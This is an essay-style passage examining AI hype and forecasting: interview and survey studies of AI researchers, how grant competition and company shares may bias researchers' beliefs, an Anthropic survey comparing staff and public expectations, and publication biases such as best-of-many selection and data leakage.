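We can learn much less from the interviews about how large the exaggeration is. A researcher who promises a result in three years might privately expect it in four years or in ten, and could describe either as a slight exaggeration that everyone makes. To measure the gap, someone would have to compare each proposal with the applicant's private estimate at the time. Jingyi Qiu, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, has tried to measure a related gap, between the claims in scientific papers and their actual findings. According to MIDAS's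 *Measuring AI Hype*, she first asked a language model to rate how much each abstract overstated its paper's findings, but this failed.

Asking researchers whether they exaggerate also misses those whose views hype has changed most, because they believe what they say. Marta knew she was exaggerating when she wrote her grant application, but a year later her private estimate had moved towards her promise, so she had less to admit. A colleague who had become certain of 2030 would have nothing to admit and would sound more innocent than Marta in an interview.

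Interviewees may also be modest because of the setting. A sociologist who asks about hype suggests by asking that it is a problem, and few scientists would want to defend it. The same scientists may speak very differently to investors.

### AI as "just a tool"

In 2019, Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick interviewed 18 university researchers who used AI to study population health, ten in Britain and eight in Canada, for *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* (2020). The interviews were meant to be about research ethics, but nine of the ten British researchers and four of the eight Canadians talked about exaggerated public accounts of AI. Sixteen of the 18 regarded AI as one more research tool. One called machine learning "more flexible statistical methods", and another said that a lot of AI was "generally not that useful and not that good".

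Samuel and colleagues call this "epistemic modesty", a term from earlier research for scientists' readiness to admit how uncertain their field is, but say they cannot conclude that the researchers were equally modest elsewhere. The interviewees mostly attributed the exaggeration to others, such as reporters, companies and computer scientists who announced that they would make doctors irrelevant. One suspected that some researchers called their work AI only because the name attracted funding.

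The researchers were partly wrong about the press. In interviews, they complained about stories that promised miracles and stories that warned of robots replacing doctors. Samuel and colleagues checked 90 British and Canadian newspaper articles about AI in health, published between July 2018 and July 2019, and judged 78 positive, eight balanced and four negative. Alarming stories were much rarer than the researchers had suggested. Ten articles said AI was as good as experts or better, while 37 presented it as a useful aid to health workers. The researchers had probably been thinking of coverage of AI in general. Even people who know a technology well can therefore misjudge what the public hears about it, and a researcher who plays down AI to calm a frightened public may be addressing readers who are already hopeful.

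The positive articles contained plenty of hype. One headline announced a revolution in cancer treatment, although doctors could not yet use the system it described. Several newspapers reported that computers could detect dementia years in advance, but most said little or nothing about the small sample in the study behind the claim.

Uncertainty can get lost even when researchers are honest and have nothing to sell, because their audience may not want to hear about it. One interviewee had tried to show doctors how uncertain an algorithm's results were. The doctors asked, "why would you show me something you're not sure about?" The interviewee pointed out that a blood test gives a number without any margin of error, and that a busy doctor may have a minute to decide. A minister who wants to know when AI will read scans may be just as impatient with a range of 15 years.

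### Keeping up with the field

The largest of the interview studies, *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues, 2025), draws on interviews with 108 machine-learning researchers about hype, publication pressure and the difficulty of explaining technical work. According to a 2024 summary from the University of Notre Dame, whose technology ethics lab funded the project, the interviewees often had to correct inflated hopes and unrealistic fears, some inspired by films such as *The Terminator*. They also felt pressure to publish more papers faster and moved from one big conference deadline to the next, which left their papers less polished and more prone to error.

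IBM, which sells AI products, is funding the Notre Dame lab with $20 million over ten years. The study's funder therefore has a stake in how people see AI, although complaints about rushed and faulty papers do not make the industry look good.

Researchers now also make videos and post on social media. They can use these to correct a newspaper's mistake, but also to promote a paper, and they compete for attention with everyone else who posts. The publisher's description of Gallagher's *AI Through the Experts' Eyes*, a later book that draws on more than 100 interviews, accordingly calls the hype "both external and internal". Interviews can show that researchers feel hurried and believe their papers suffer, but counting the errors would require examining the papers.

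### How many researchers worry most about hype?

Interview studies can't show how common a view is, because their samples are small and weren't chosen to represent the field. The survey with the most respondents is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London (UCL). The team emailed invitations to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, about 20 months before the results came out in March 2026.

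Of those invited, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, after dropping any that were incomplete or lacked consent. The stated response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started, but the analysed responses came from only 4.3% of those invited. Just over three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The team accepts that people interested in the survey's questions were probably more likely to reply.

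Respondents wrote 3,718 answers to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the answers into categories, sometimes putting one answer in two or three. Hype came up in 5.1% of the answers, or about 190. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%) were more common.

The 5.1% may understate how many respondents thought public claims about AI were inflated, because someone can believe that most of these claims are inflated and still worry more about fraud. The categories also overlap. Another 5.4% of answers concerned public misunderstanding of AI, and one of these complained that people fail to recognise current AI as "a fancy description of various statistical methods", which could easily count as a complaint about hype. One answer in the hype category objected both to people who oversell AI and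 to people who see it as evil.

Researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to name hype as their chief worry (7% compared with 4%), though both figures are low. Perhaps this is because they see both the advertising and the product, or because they fear for their jobs if investors lose patience. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The gap was larger between people with different views on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though the survey didn't define the term. About 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Hype was the chief worry of 10% of those who disagreed, but of only 2% of those who agreed.

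This is what we should expect if researchers who call a claim "hype" are partly making a forecast. Suppose a company says its systems will soon do most office work. A researcher who thinks AGI is certain to come may find the claim a little early, while one who thinks it may never come will call it hype. They can agree about everything today's systems do and still disagree about whether the claim is hype. So when a researcher tells the health ministry that a claim is hype, the official should ask what the researcher expects to happen instead, and why.

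### Does distance breed confidence?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment" in AI, and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. This conclusion is close to MacKenzie's certainty trough, but the survey gives it little support, mainly because they did not measure how certain respondents were.

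O'Donovan and colleagues found a wide range of worries, with none dominating. This shows that researchers differ from one another, but not that each of them is unsure. Ten people who were each certain about a different danger would produce the same spread of answers as ten people full of doubt. The team chose not to ask for probabilities because they think such questions hide uncertainty and diversity. Other researchers dispute this, but either way the team had no direct measure of how confident each researcher was.

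Comparing researchers with the public doesn't help much either. Some 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a British public survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said that AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, against 36% of the British public. If distance simply bred enchantment, the public should have been the more enthusiastic group. (The comparison is rough, since the researchers came from 92 countries and the public survey was from 2023.)

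MacKenzie's version is compatible with a sceptical public. But under it, people such as managers, investors and buyers should be the most confident, and the survey did not sample them as a group. Researchers should be very doubtful, yet half of them called AGI inevitable. They could still have been very unsure about when it would arrive.

The higher rate of worry about hype among company researchers might support the theory if they are closer to the most advanced systems. Some are, but many firms only apply systems that others have built. Company researchers were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which sounds more like confidence than doubt.

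Samuel and colleagues have somewhat better evidence for an effect of distance. They suggest that daily work with AI makes it seem ordinary, while the same methods look new and exciting from further away. One interviewee called their own machine learning statistics, never AI, but thought of AI in another field as "a potential weapon". This illustrates the suggestion well, but it is only one person, and AI in the other field may really have been more dangerous.

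A proper test would ask people who work on AI to different degrees when they expect the same achievement and how sure they are. The UCL survey provides part of the data for this, because the team asked how far each person's job involved AI. About 75% said "mostly" and 20% said "somewhat". If the team had also asked both groups for a range of years for a specific achievement, it could have checked whether the "mostly" group gave wider ranges.

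### The AAAI survey and the limits of scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked its community more directly about AI's prospects. The survey was part of a study of the future of AI research that 24 experienced researchers carried out between summer 2024 and spring 2025. AIhub announced the results on 7 March 2025 in *Report on the future of AI research*. Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research (AAAI, 2025).

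In the most widely reported result, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means building larger models with more data and computing power. Respondents could choose which of the study's 17 themes to answer questions about, so the 76% is probably a share of those who chose AGI, not of all 475 respondents.

TechSpot presented the finding as a sign of growing scepticism about scaling, and added that researchers saw diminishing returns on the investment. These are separate claims, because scaling could fall short of AGI and still produce enormous improvements. The health ministry, for instance, needs to know whether AI will read chest X-rays reliably, and a system could do that without being able to write a novel or run a company. The 76% figure does not show that progress is about to slow, because the survey did not cover that question.

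The report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired, covers public views of AI. Only 36% of respondents, about 170 people, answered its questions, and 79% of them disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality. The chapter takes this to mean that they thought AI was overblown. Most of those who disagreed probably did think so, but the question didn't specify whether perception was too high or too low, so a researcher who thought the public badly underestimated AI would also have disagreed.

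The next question was how the mismatch was hindering AI research, so anyone who thought the mismatch did no harm had to reject the question's premise. About 74% chose the answer that hype was driving the direction of research. This is still useful as a report of how the field felt to its members, and it fits what Galanos heard about researchers tailoring their proposals.

Even "AI" may have meant different things to different respondents. The chapter borrows a comparison from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who imagine a language in which "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines. Almost any statement about what "vehicles" can do would be wrong for most of them. A respondent thinking of self-driving trucks, which had not arrived when forecasters predicted, could fairly say that people expected too much of AI, while one thinking of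 language models might have had much less reason to say so.

The chapter says that AI's past hype has followed Gartner's curve, a claim the evidence only partly supports. It also describes veterans trying to remain "honest brokers" while people "quite new to the field" make claims that are out of line with reality. Long experience is a good reason to listen to the veterans, but they also have a stake, because they lose authority if the newcomers turn out to be right. AAAI returned to the subject with a video discussion, which Smith (2026) introduced in *AAAI presidential panel*. Two of the four panellists, Brooks and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, were already well known for criticising claims about AI.

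### When "hype" is the mistaken forecast

AI has improved a great deal since the AAAI survey, especially at reasoning. Just over half of the respondents answered the survey's questions about reasoning, and about 62% of those estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. In July 2025, four months after the report, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without the symbolic proof software that Google DeepMind had relied on a year earlier. This was an early sign that those respondents had overestimated the need for symbolic techniques.

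This doesn't refute the 76%, who were talking about AGI. A system can be excellent at mathematics without being able to do most other intellectual work. Besides making models larger, developers have changed how they train them, so if AGI arrived next year, the 76% could reply that the approaches of early 2025 had not produced it. Their answer had no date and no clear test, so it will be hard to show whether they were right.

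The interviewees who called machine learning "just statistics" in 2019 described the method correctly, but we can't predict how good a system will become from the fact that it works by statistics. Anyone who took the phrase as a forecast would have been badly prepared for the next seven years. The interviewees may well have been justified in dismissing some claims made in 2019 as hype, because those claims went beyond the evidence.

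The AAAI report suggests why researchers might err on the side of caution. Its chapter on ethics and safety says that AI went through several winters because of overpromising, and that other computer scientists often viewed the field with suspicion. AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and left the subject to philosophers and others. But this caution had a drawback, which the chapter illustrates with a recent example. Even five years before the report, it says, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system's behaviour with instructions in plain English, such as to answer as a peaceful and wise person would. Developers were doing this by the time the report came out.

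## Do funding and employers change what researchers claim and believe?

The researchers who told Galanos that they exaggerate to win funding must have thought it worked. Studies have found that grant applications with more promotional language are more likely to succeed, although nobody has shown that the language is the cause. An employer's influence is harder to isolate. People at AI companies expect more of AI than outsiders do, but this could be because they have money at stake, because people who already expected more chose to work there, or because they see things that outsiders don't.

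### Why competition for grants rewards big promises

Suppose Marta and five rivals apply for one grant to build a scan-reading system, and each project would take eight years. If Marta writes eight in her application and a rival writes five, the rival looks like better value, so Marta writes five next time. Reviewers who notice that applicants understate the time may start adding three years to every estimate, and an applicant who honestly writes eight then looks as if she needs eleven.

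Competition for grants can favour optimists even if every applicant is honest. Suppose the six teams make sincere guesses that range from four years to twelve, and the reviewers fund the team that guessed four. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. A health ministry that consults grant holders will therefore hear from the more optimistic part of the field.

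The evidence on grant language comes mostly from health research. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, studied 901,717 abstracts of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1985 and 2020. They looked for adjectives that had become more or less common and read examples of each in context. They counted an adjective as hype if applicants often used it to promote their work and removing it would lose no information, as with "powerful" in "a powerful new methodology". Of the 139 adjectives that qualified, 130 had become more common. The share of abstracts containing at least one rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020.

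Successful applicants had clearly changed their style, but Millar and colleagues had no rejected applications to compare them with, so they couldn't tell whether the new style helped win funding. Applicants may also have been copying the funder. Asian Scientist's *How Scientists Are ‘Hyping’ Their Research Proposals* (2024) reported that the NIH's own calls for proposals had become more promotional too. The NIH tells reviewers to score "significance" and "innovation", so an applicant is hardly being deceptive by calling their work "innovative".

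*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) covers rejected as well as funded proposals. It analyses 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and 3,210 from one American university to the NIH and the US National Science Foundation. In the typical proposal, about one word in 100 was promotional. After allowing for the applicant's record, age, field and other differences, each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46% higher odds of winning funding from the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

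Kellogg Insight's *A little hype can help scientists win grants* described a 46% increase in the odds of success as an increase in likelihood, but odds are not the same as probability. For a typical Danish applicant, doubling promotional words from 1% to 2% of the text was associated with a rise in the chance of funding from about 15% to about 20%, which is still a large difference for a few dozen words.

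Peng and colleagues argue that promotional language conveys real merit. Proposals with more promotional words also cited more unusual combinations of earlier research, a common measure of originality. But they found no detectable link between this measure and funding. If the words worked by alerting reviewers to original ideas, the more original proposals should have done better. The words may convey some other merit, strong applicants may write more confidently, or the words may persuade reviewers regardless of merit.

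*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024), by Huilian Qiu, Peng and colleagues, shares several authors and much of its data with the first analysis. It reports that promotional words made up 1.2% of the text for the youngest lead researchers and 0.8% for the oldest. This fits what De Togni and colleagues heard from early-career scientists, who felt they had to show promise. Applicants asking for the most money also used more of these words than those asking for the least.

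Only an experiment could show that promotional language itself wins funding. Millar and Budgell, in *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, added phrases such as "convincing evidence" to research abstracts and asked chiropractic students to rate them. The first 36 students rated the promotional versions about the same as the originals. The trial was still running, and students are poor stand-ins for a grant panel, but the result is a reason to doubt that a few promotional words sway readers.

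All these studies measure tone. Words like "novel" and "critical" don't give a date, and Marta's promise of a working system by 2030 might not include any word on the list. To find out whether funders reward overpromising in AI, someone would have to compare dated promises in funded and rejected proposals, then check what the funded projects delivered.

### Who pays AI researchers?

Companies have become a much larger part of AI research. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that the share of new AI PhDs from American universities who took industry jobs rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used a broader category, "notable" models, and attributed nearly 90% of those released in 2024 to industry, though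 universities still led in highly cited research.

Many researchers who stay in universities also receive company money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They traced the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. This shows how common the ties are, but not that the money changed anyone's opinion. The count would include a professor who had a Google fellowship as a student and has criticised the company ever since.

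Staff at AI laboratories have a more direct stake, because their pay often includes shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic began presenting its share offering to investors on 10 November 2026, according to its *Announcements* page. By the end of that month, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was describing it as a $1 trillion public company. A researcher with $3 million of these shares would lose $600,000 if investors became gloomier about AI and the price fell by a fifth.

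The risk of losing shares can also keep people quiet. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story came out. Until then, anyone who judged former employees' opinions by their public statements would have underestimated how many were critical.

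### Three reasons why insiders might expect more

Suppose researchers at AI companies expect a machine to match radiologists five years sooner than university researchers do. The simplest explanation is that they want their employer to succeed and so come to believe it will. But optimists may also be more likely to choose those jobs, since few people want to spend their careers on something they expect to fail. Company researchers may also see better evidence, such as unreleased systems.

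Researchers' job choices can create a large gap in opinion between companies and universities without changing anyone's mind. Imagine 100 researchers, 30 of whom believe that AI will match radiologists by 2030. If 40% of the believers and 10% of the doubters take company jobs, the companies get 12 believers and seven doubters. Believers then make up 63% of company researchers and 22% of those left in universities. Academics are now more sceptical than the field as a whole, so the health ministry would be wrong to treat them as the neutral group.

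The best way to detect this kind of sorting is to ask people for forecasts before they take the job. If new recruits are as optimistic in their first week as colleagues who have been there for five years, the job probably didn't cause their optimism. Daniel Kokotajlo is a rare case where we know the order of events. He published a forecast of rapid AI progress in 2021 and then joined OpenAI. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign the agreement, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth, and he went on predicting very rapid progress. His shares evidently didn't produce his forecasts, but he was unusually stubborn, so we can infer little about his colleagues from his case.

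A company could test whether its staff have better evidence by giving outside researchers the same unreleased systems for several months and seeing whether the outsiders' forecasts move towards those of its staff. Later, everyone could check whose forecasts were right.

To isolate the effect of a financial stake, a study would need to compare people who have seen the same evidence but have different amounts to gain. It could compare engineers on the same team who joined a few months apart, just before and just after a jump in the company's value. They would have similar knowledge and motives for joining but very different paper fortunes, so if the richer group expected more of AI, the money would be the most likely reason. Comparing employees who own many shares with those who own few wouldn't be enough, because the largest holders often joined early, when only strong believers would have.

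### Can a stake change what someone sincerely believes?

Nobody seems to have published that comparison for an AI company, but economists have run experiments that assign participants' stakes at random. This rules out the other two explanations, since participants don't choose their side and all see the same evidence.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews one series of these experiments. Students read 27 pages of material from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. Each student played one side and bargained over a settlement. Before bargaining, they privately guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming within $5,000 to encourage honest guesses. Among students who knew their role before they read the file, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 more on average than those playing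 the driver. When students learned their role only after reading, the gap was about $6,900. Most of the bias therefore seems to have arisen during the reading, as students noticed or trusted the facts that helped their own side.

Researchers at an AI company are in a similar position to the students who knew their role from the start, because they read each new result already knowing which conclusion would benefit them.

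Having to persuade others can have the same effect. In *Deception and self-deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave people an intelligence test and told some of them that they could earn money by convincing interviewers they had done well. Before any interviews took place, these participants rated their own performance more highly than the others did, even though the experimenters paid for accurate ratings. The more confident participants were also more persuasive. The need to persuade may also be why Marta's estimate rose from 40% to 60% after a year of talking up her project.

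Practice in arguing doesn't seem to stop people from persuading themselves. The same two economists and Egon Tripodi studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. They report in *Self-Persuasion* (2022) that debaters' beliefs about factual questions shifted towards the side they had to defend, again despite rewards for accuracy.

These experiments show that a stake can bias honest people within an hour, but we can't use them to calculate how many years a stake adds to or takes off an AI forecast. The stakes were tiny compared with a laboratory employee's shares, and lasted an afternoon rather than a career. But researchers also have colleagues who point out their mistakes and experiments that fail, which should keep them realistic about what a system can do today. This feedback helps less with predictions about 2030, because nobody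 can check them yet and someone with a stake can choose more freely among plausible ones.

Two studies from outside the laboratory suggest that the effect also occurs in working life. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a survey that asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to list comparable districts. Teachers in the districts the unions listed earned about $700 a year more than those in the districts the boards listed. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the home purchases of managers who packaged and sold mortgages before the 2008 crash. If these managers had secretly expected a crash, they should have sold their own houses or put off buying. But they did no better than lawyers and share analysts with no connection to housing, and some bought more aggressively. So they probably believed in what they were selling, even though they knew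 more about mortgages than almost anyone.

Speech researchers seem to have been similarly sincere. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues were convinced that natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away. They kept saying so for decades, while companies raised money on the promise. He admits to being "one of the people making the promises". Fulfilling them took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

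But a biased person can still be right. Geoffrey Hinton had a strong personal reason to believe in neural networks, because he had staked his career on them when most of the field dismissed them. He turned out to be right, and the colleagues who discounted his opinion were mistaken.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

The most detailed recent comparison between AI insiders and the public comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026, *The AI expectations gap*) put mostly the same questions to 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults. Both groups estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for them. About 91% of staff thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

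The two groups also reported different experiences. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff said it let them finish a task in a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now, but only 5% of US workers said the same of their own jobs.

A Korean account by Junghwan Park, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the design more fully. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the public through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled its own staff, from all departments, without weighting. Half of the public sample answered about 2027 instead of 2030. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, whereas 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question. Sacher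 and colleagues left these answers out. If 15% had said "don't know" to the Nobel question, the 39% would be about 33% of everyone asked.

The Nobel question gives a fairer comparison than the question about people's own jobs, because everyone is judging the same event. A programmer and a plumber can hold identical views of AI and still give very different answers about their own jobs. Even so, the 91% is the share of staff who answered yes, not how sure they are, so a modest difference in belief could look like a huge one. If every employee put the chance at 55% and every member of the public put it at 45%, all of the staff might answer yes and all of the public no.

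The most dramatic figure from the survey also calls for caution because it depends heavily on an economic model. IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the median growth in US output in 2030 as 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public, compared with 2.2% in the previous year. Nobody in either group predicted the 2030 figures directly; Sacher and colleagues calculated them by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's own model. The figures are still useful for comparing the two groups.

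The employees' financial stake could explain part of the gap. They answered about three months before Anthropic began presenting its shares to investors, and many had a lot to gain if others adopted their expectations. They had little reason to lie, because one employee's answer to a poll can't move the share price, but the experiments show that a stake can bias what people sincerely believe. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now and disagreed about the future, where self-serving beliefs are hardest to disprove.

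The staff's financial stake explains their other answers less well. Most of them expected US unemployment to exceed 12% by 2030, up from 4.2% at the time, while most US workers expected it to stay around 8% or lower. A company hoping for friendly regulators would be unlikely to choose to spread that forecast, although it does imply that the product is powerful. It is also unclear whether company shares are needed to explain a gap this size, since experts of many kinds are more hopeful about AI than the public. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and about 1,000 experts, many of whom worked in universities, for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. That question was about benefit, not speed, so it is only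 a rough parallel.

Optimists' choice of employer probably explains much of the difference. According to Nolan, Anthropic built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity, and a person who thinks powerful AI is a fantasy has little reason to join such a company. If this sorting alone explained the gap between 39% and 91%, believers would have to be about 16 times as likely as doubters to join Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't recruit from the whole adult population. If 70% of the engineers and other professionals it might hire already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, believers would need to be only about four times as likely to join. Sacher and colleagues could test this by asking new recruits the same questions on their first day.

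There is also good reason to think the staff see better evidence. IT之家 points out that they have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. It also tracked individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, since people may take up a tool just when they start a productive project, and Anthropic was again studying itself. Still, the 59% of staff who report very large time savings are describing their own daily experience.

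The staff see AI's limitations too. CTB with Zhou Zhou's newsletter *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (2026), which summarises both Anthropic studies, reports that the company's agents spend 80% of their time waiting for a human to reply. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. An outsider who has only seen an impressive demonstration might not think of this problem.

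Insiders and the public agree about present-day AI, which complicates this explanation. If insiders expected more mainly because they had used better systems, they should also have rated today's AI more highly than the public did. Perhaps insiders answered only about released products, or perhaps they expect more because they see how quickly each model improves on the last. The second possibility would explain why the two groups agree about the present but not about 2030. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, also implies it when he says that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI.

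If McCrory is right that Anthropic's staff are simply ahead, workers elsewhere should report similar time savings by early 2028, and the public's expectations should rise over the same period. The first result fits this. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September 2026, the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. But one month is too short to show much of a trend, and publicity could have had the same effect as experience.

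The survey also asked about subjects on which the staff have unequal expertise. Their median estimate was that AI would be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. Engineers who do that work are probably the best people to ask, even though they have the most to gain. Few of Anthropic's salespeople or recruiters know what a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry involves, and a chemist who had used the same models could judge that question better.

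The health ministry shouldn't dismiss the 91% as salesmanship, but it also shouldn't treat it as the considered judgement of 1,334 independent experts. These people share an employer, often joined it for the same reasons and probably hear many of the same arguments at work, so if some of them are wrong, many of the others probably are too.

### Critics and safety campaigners have stakes too

A charity that warns about dangerous AI would struggle to raise money if its donors decided that powerful AI was a century away, so its staff have a stake in short forecasts, as Anthropic's staff do. Money probably matters less for them, since many could earn far more at an AI company, and self-selection probably matters more, because hardly anyone joins such a charity without already being worried about AI. Some safety researchers also test new models before release, so they may have seen evidence that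 most academics have not. A stake also doesn't always determine what people publish. Muehlhauser worked for a major funder of AI safety when he wrote his review of past forecasts, which documented a long series of predictions that AI would advance much sooner than it did.

Companies and safety campaigners disagree bitterly about what to do, but they often agree that AI will soon be very powerful. The two sides are not independent, however. Nolan describes the safety movement as having helped to create Anthropic, and some people have backed both. Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is also a leading donor to AI safety organisations. If an official hears the same forecast from Anthropic and from one of its safety critics, both forecasts may reflect the opinion of a single circle of people.

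Academic critics of AI mainly have their reputations at stake. A professor who has spent 20 years arguing that neural networks can't reason will find it painful to change her mind, and reporters who call her for sceptical quotations will stop calling if she does. She may also have based her view on older systems. But she may have noticed real failures that a company's staff prefer not to dwell on. Asking her to name a specific task that AI will still fail at in two years, and checking the prediction then, would test whether her doubts are well founded.

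A book's title also commits its authors to a public position. It would be awkward for Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), to say that AI had proved as powerful as its makers claimed, or for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to retreat from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). But titles can mislead about what an author thinks. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil* (2024) is harshest about software marketed as able to predict crime or job performance, and much less dismissive of language models. A reader who wrote them off as sceptics would miss evidence from people who have studied prediction software closely.

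Scientists whose work AI might replace perhaps have the most obvious reason to play it down. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* reports scientists' doubts about AI leaders' medical promises, but personal ties don't always predict opinions. Eric Topol, a cardiologist interviewed for the article, calls himself a "superfan" of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who endorsed Topol's book. A cancer biologist who says that AI won't cure cancer soon may be defending her profession, but she may also know that a trial has to follow patients for years, however quickly AI finds the drug.

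Radiologists could be biased in either direction. A senior radiologist might underrate an AI system that threatens her status, while a frightened trainee might overrate it and leave for another specialty. The ministry could check for bias by asking radiologists about AI that examines tissue samples and pathologists about AI that reads X-rays. Both groups understand medical images, but neither would be forecasting the end of its own job. If each group expected AI to take over the other's work long before its own, at least one would be wrong.

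## Does the published record make AI look better or worse than it is?

A pathologist who forecasts what AI will do in radiology has no job at stake, but she has probably never used the systems she is judging. She has to rely on published papers, as most experts do outside their own specialty. Papers tend to overstate how well a system worked, and by the time a paper appears, the system it describes is often no longer among the best.

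### The best of ten

Suppose ten teams each build a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, and every program is right 80% of the time in the long run. Each team has a limited number of test scans, so luck moves its score up or down, typically by about one percentage point. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 81.5%. If only that result gets into a good journal, readers will believe the higher figure, although nobody has cheated or made a mistake.

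The size of the error depends on the noise and the number of attempts. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of ten attempts exceeds the truth by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, and the best of 100 by 2.51. A test on 1,600 scans would produce one point of noise. A test on 100 scans would produce four points, so the best of ten programs that are each right 80% of the time would score about 86%. A single team can make the same error by trying ten versions of its program and reporting only the best. Testing the winner again on new scans would bring its score back to about 80%.

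This kind of luck can't explain AI's large improvements. If a model's true score is 80%, with one point of noise, the best of a million attempts would average only about 85%. A rise from 80% to 95% over several years is real progress on the test, but a one-point lead over a rival may be luck.

Medical researchers think this selection is common. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (2026), which covers the diagnosis of appendicitis in children, points out that striking results are easier to publish than modest ones. Researchers can also emphasise whichever measure of accuracy, or whichever division of the data, makes their model look best. The review concludes that these pressures "almost certainly" affect appendicitis research, where studies often report near-perfect accuracy. This is an informed judgement, because nobody can count the disappointing models that teams never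 wrote up.

### When the test leaks into the training

Data leakage can produce much larger errors. It occurs when a program learns something in training that gives away answers in the test. Suppose a team has 10,000 X-rays from 4,000 patients and divides the images at random into training and test sets. Many patients will then have scans in both. The program may learn to recognise a patient by her pacemaker or the shape of her ribs, and so identify her pneumonia in the test without having learned what pneumonia looks like. It will do much worse in a hospital where the patients are new to it.

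*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects 20 papers in which researchers from 17 fields documented errors in their own field's use of machine learning. The errors affected 329 studies, and leakage was a problem in every field. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most of these researchers had read only the studies' papers and not the code, which could contain other errors.

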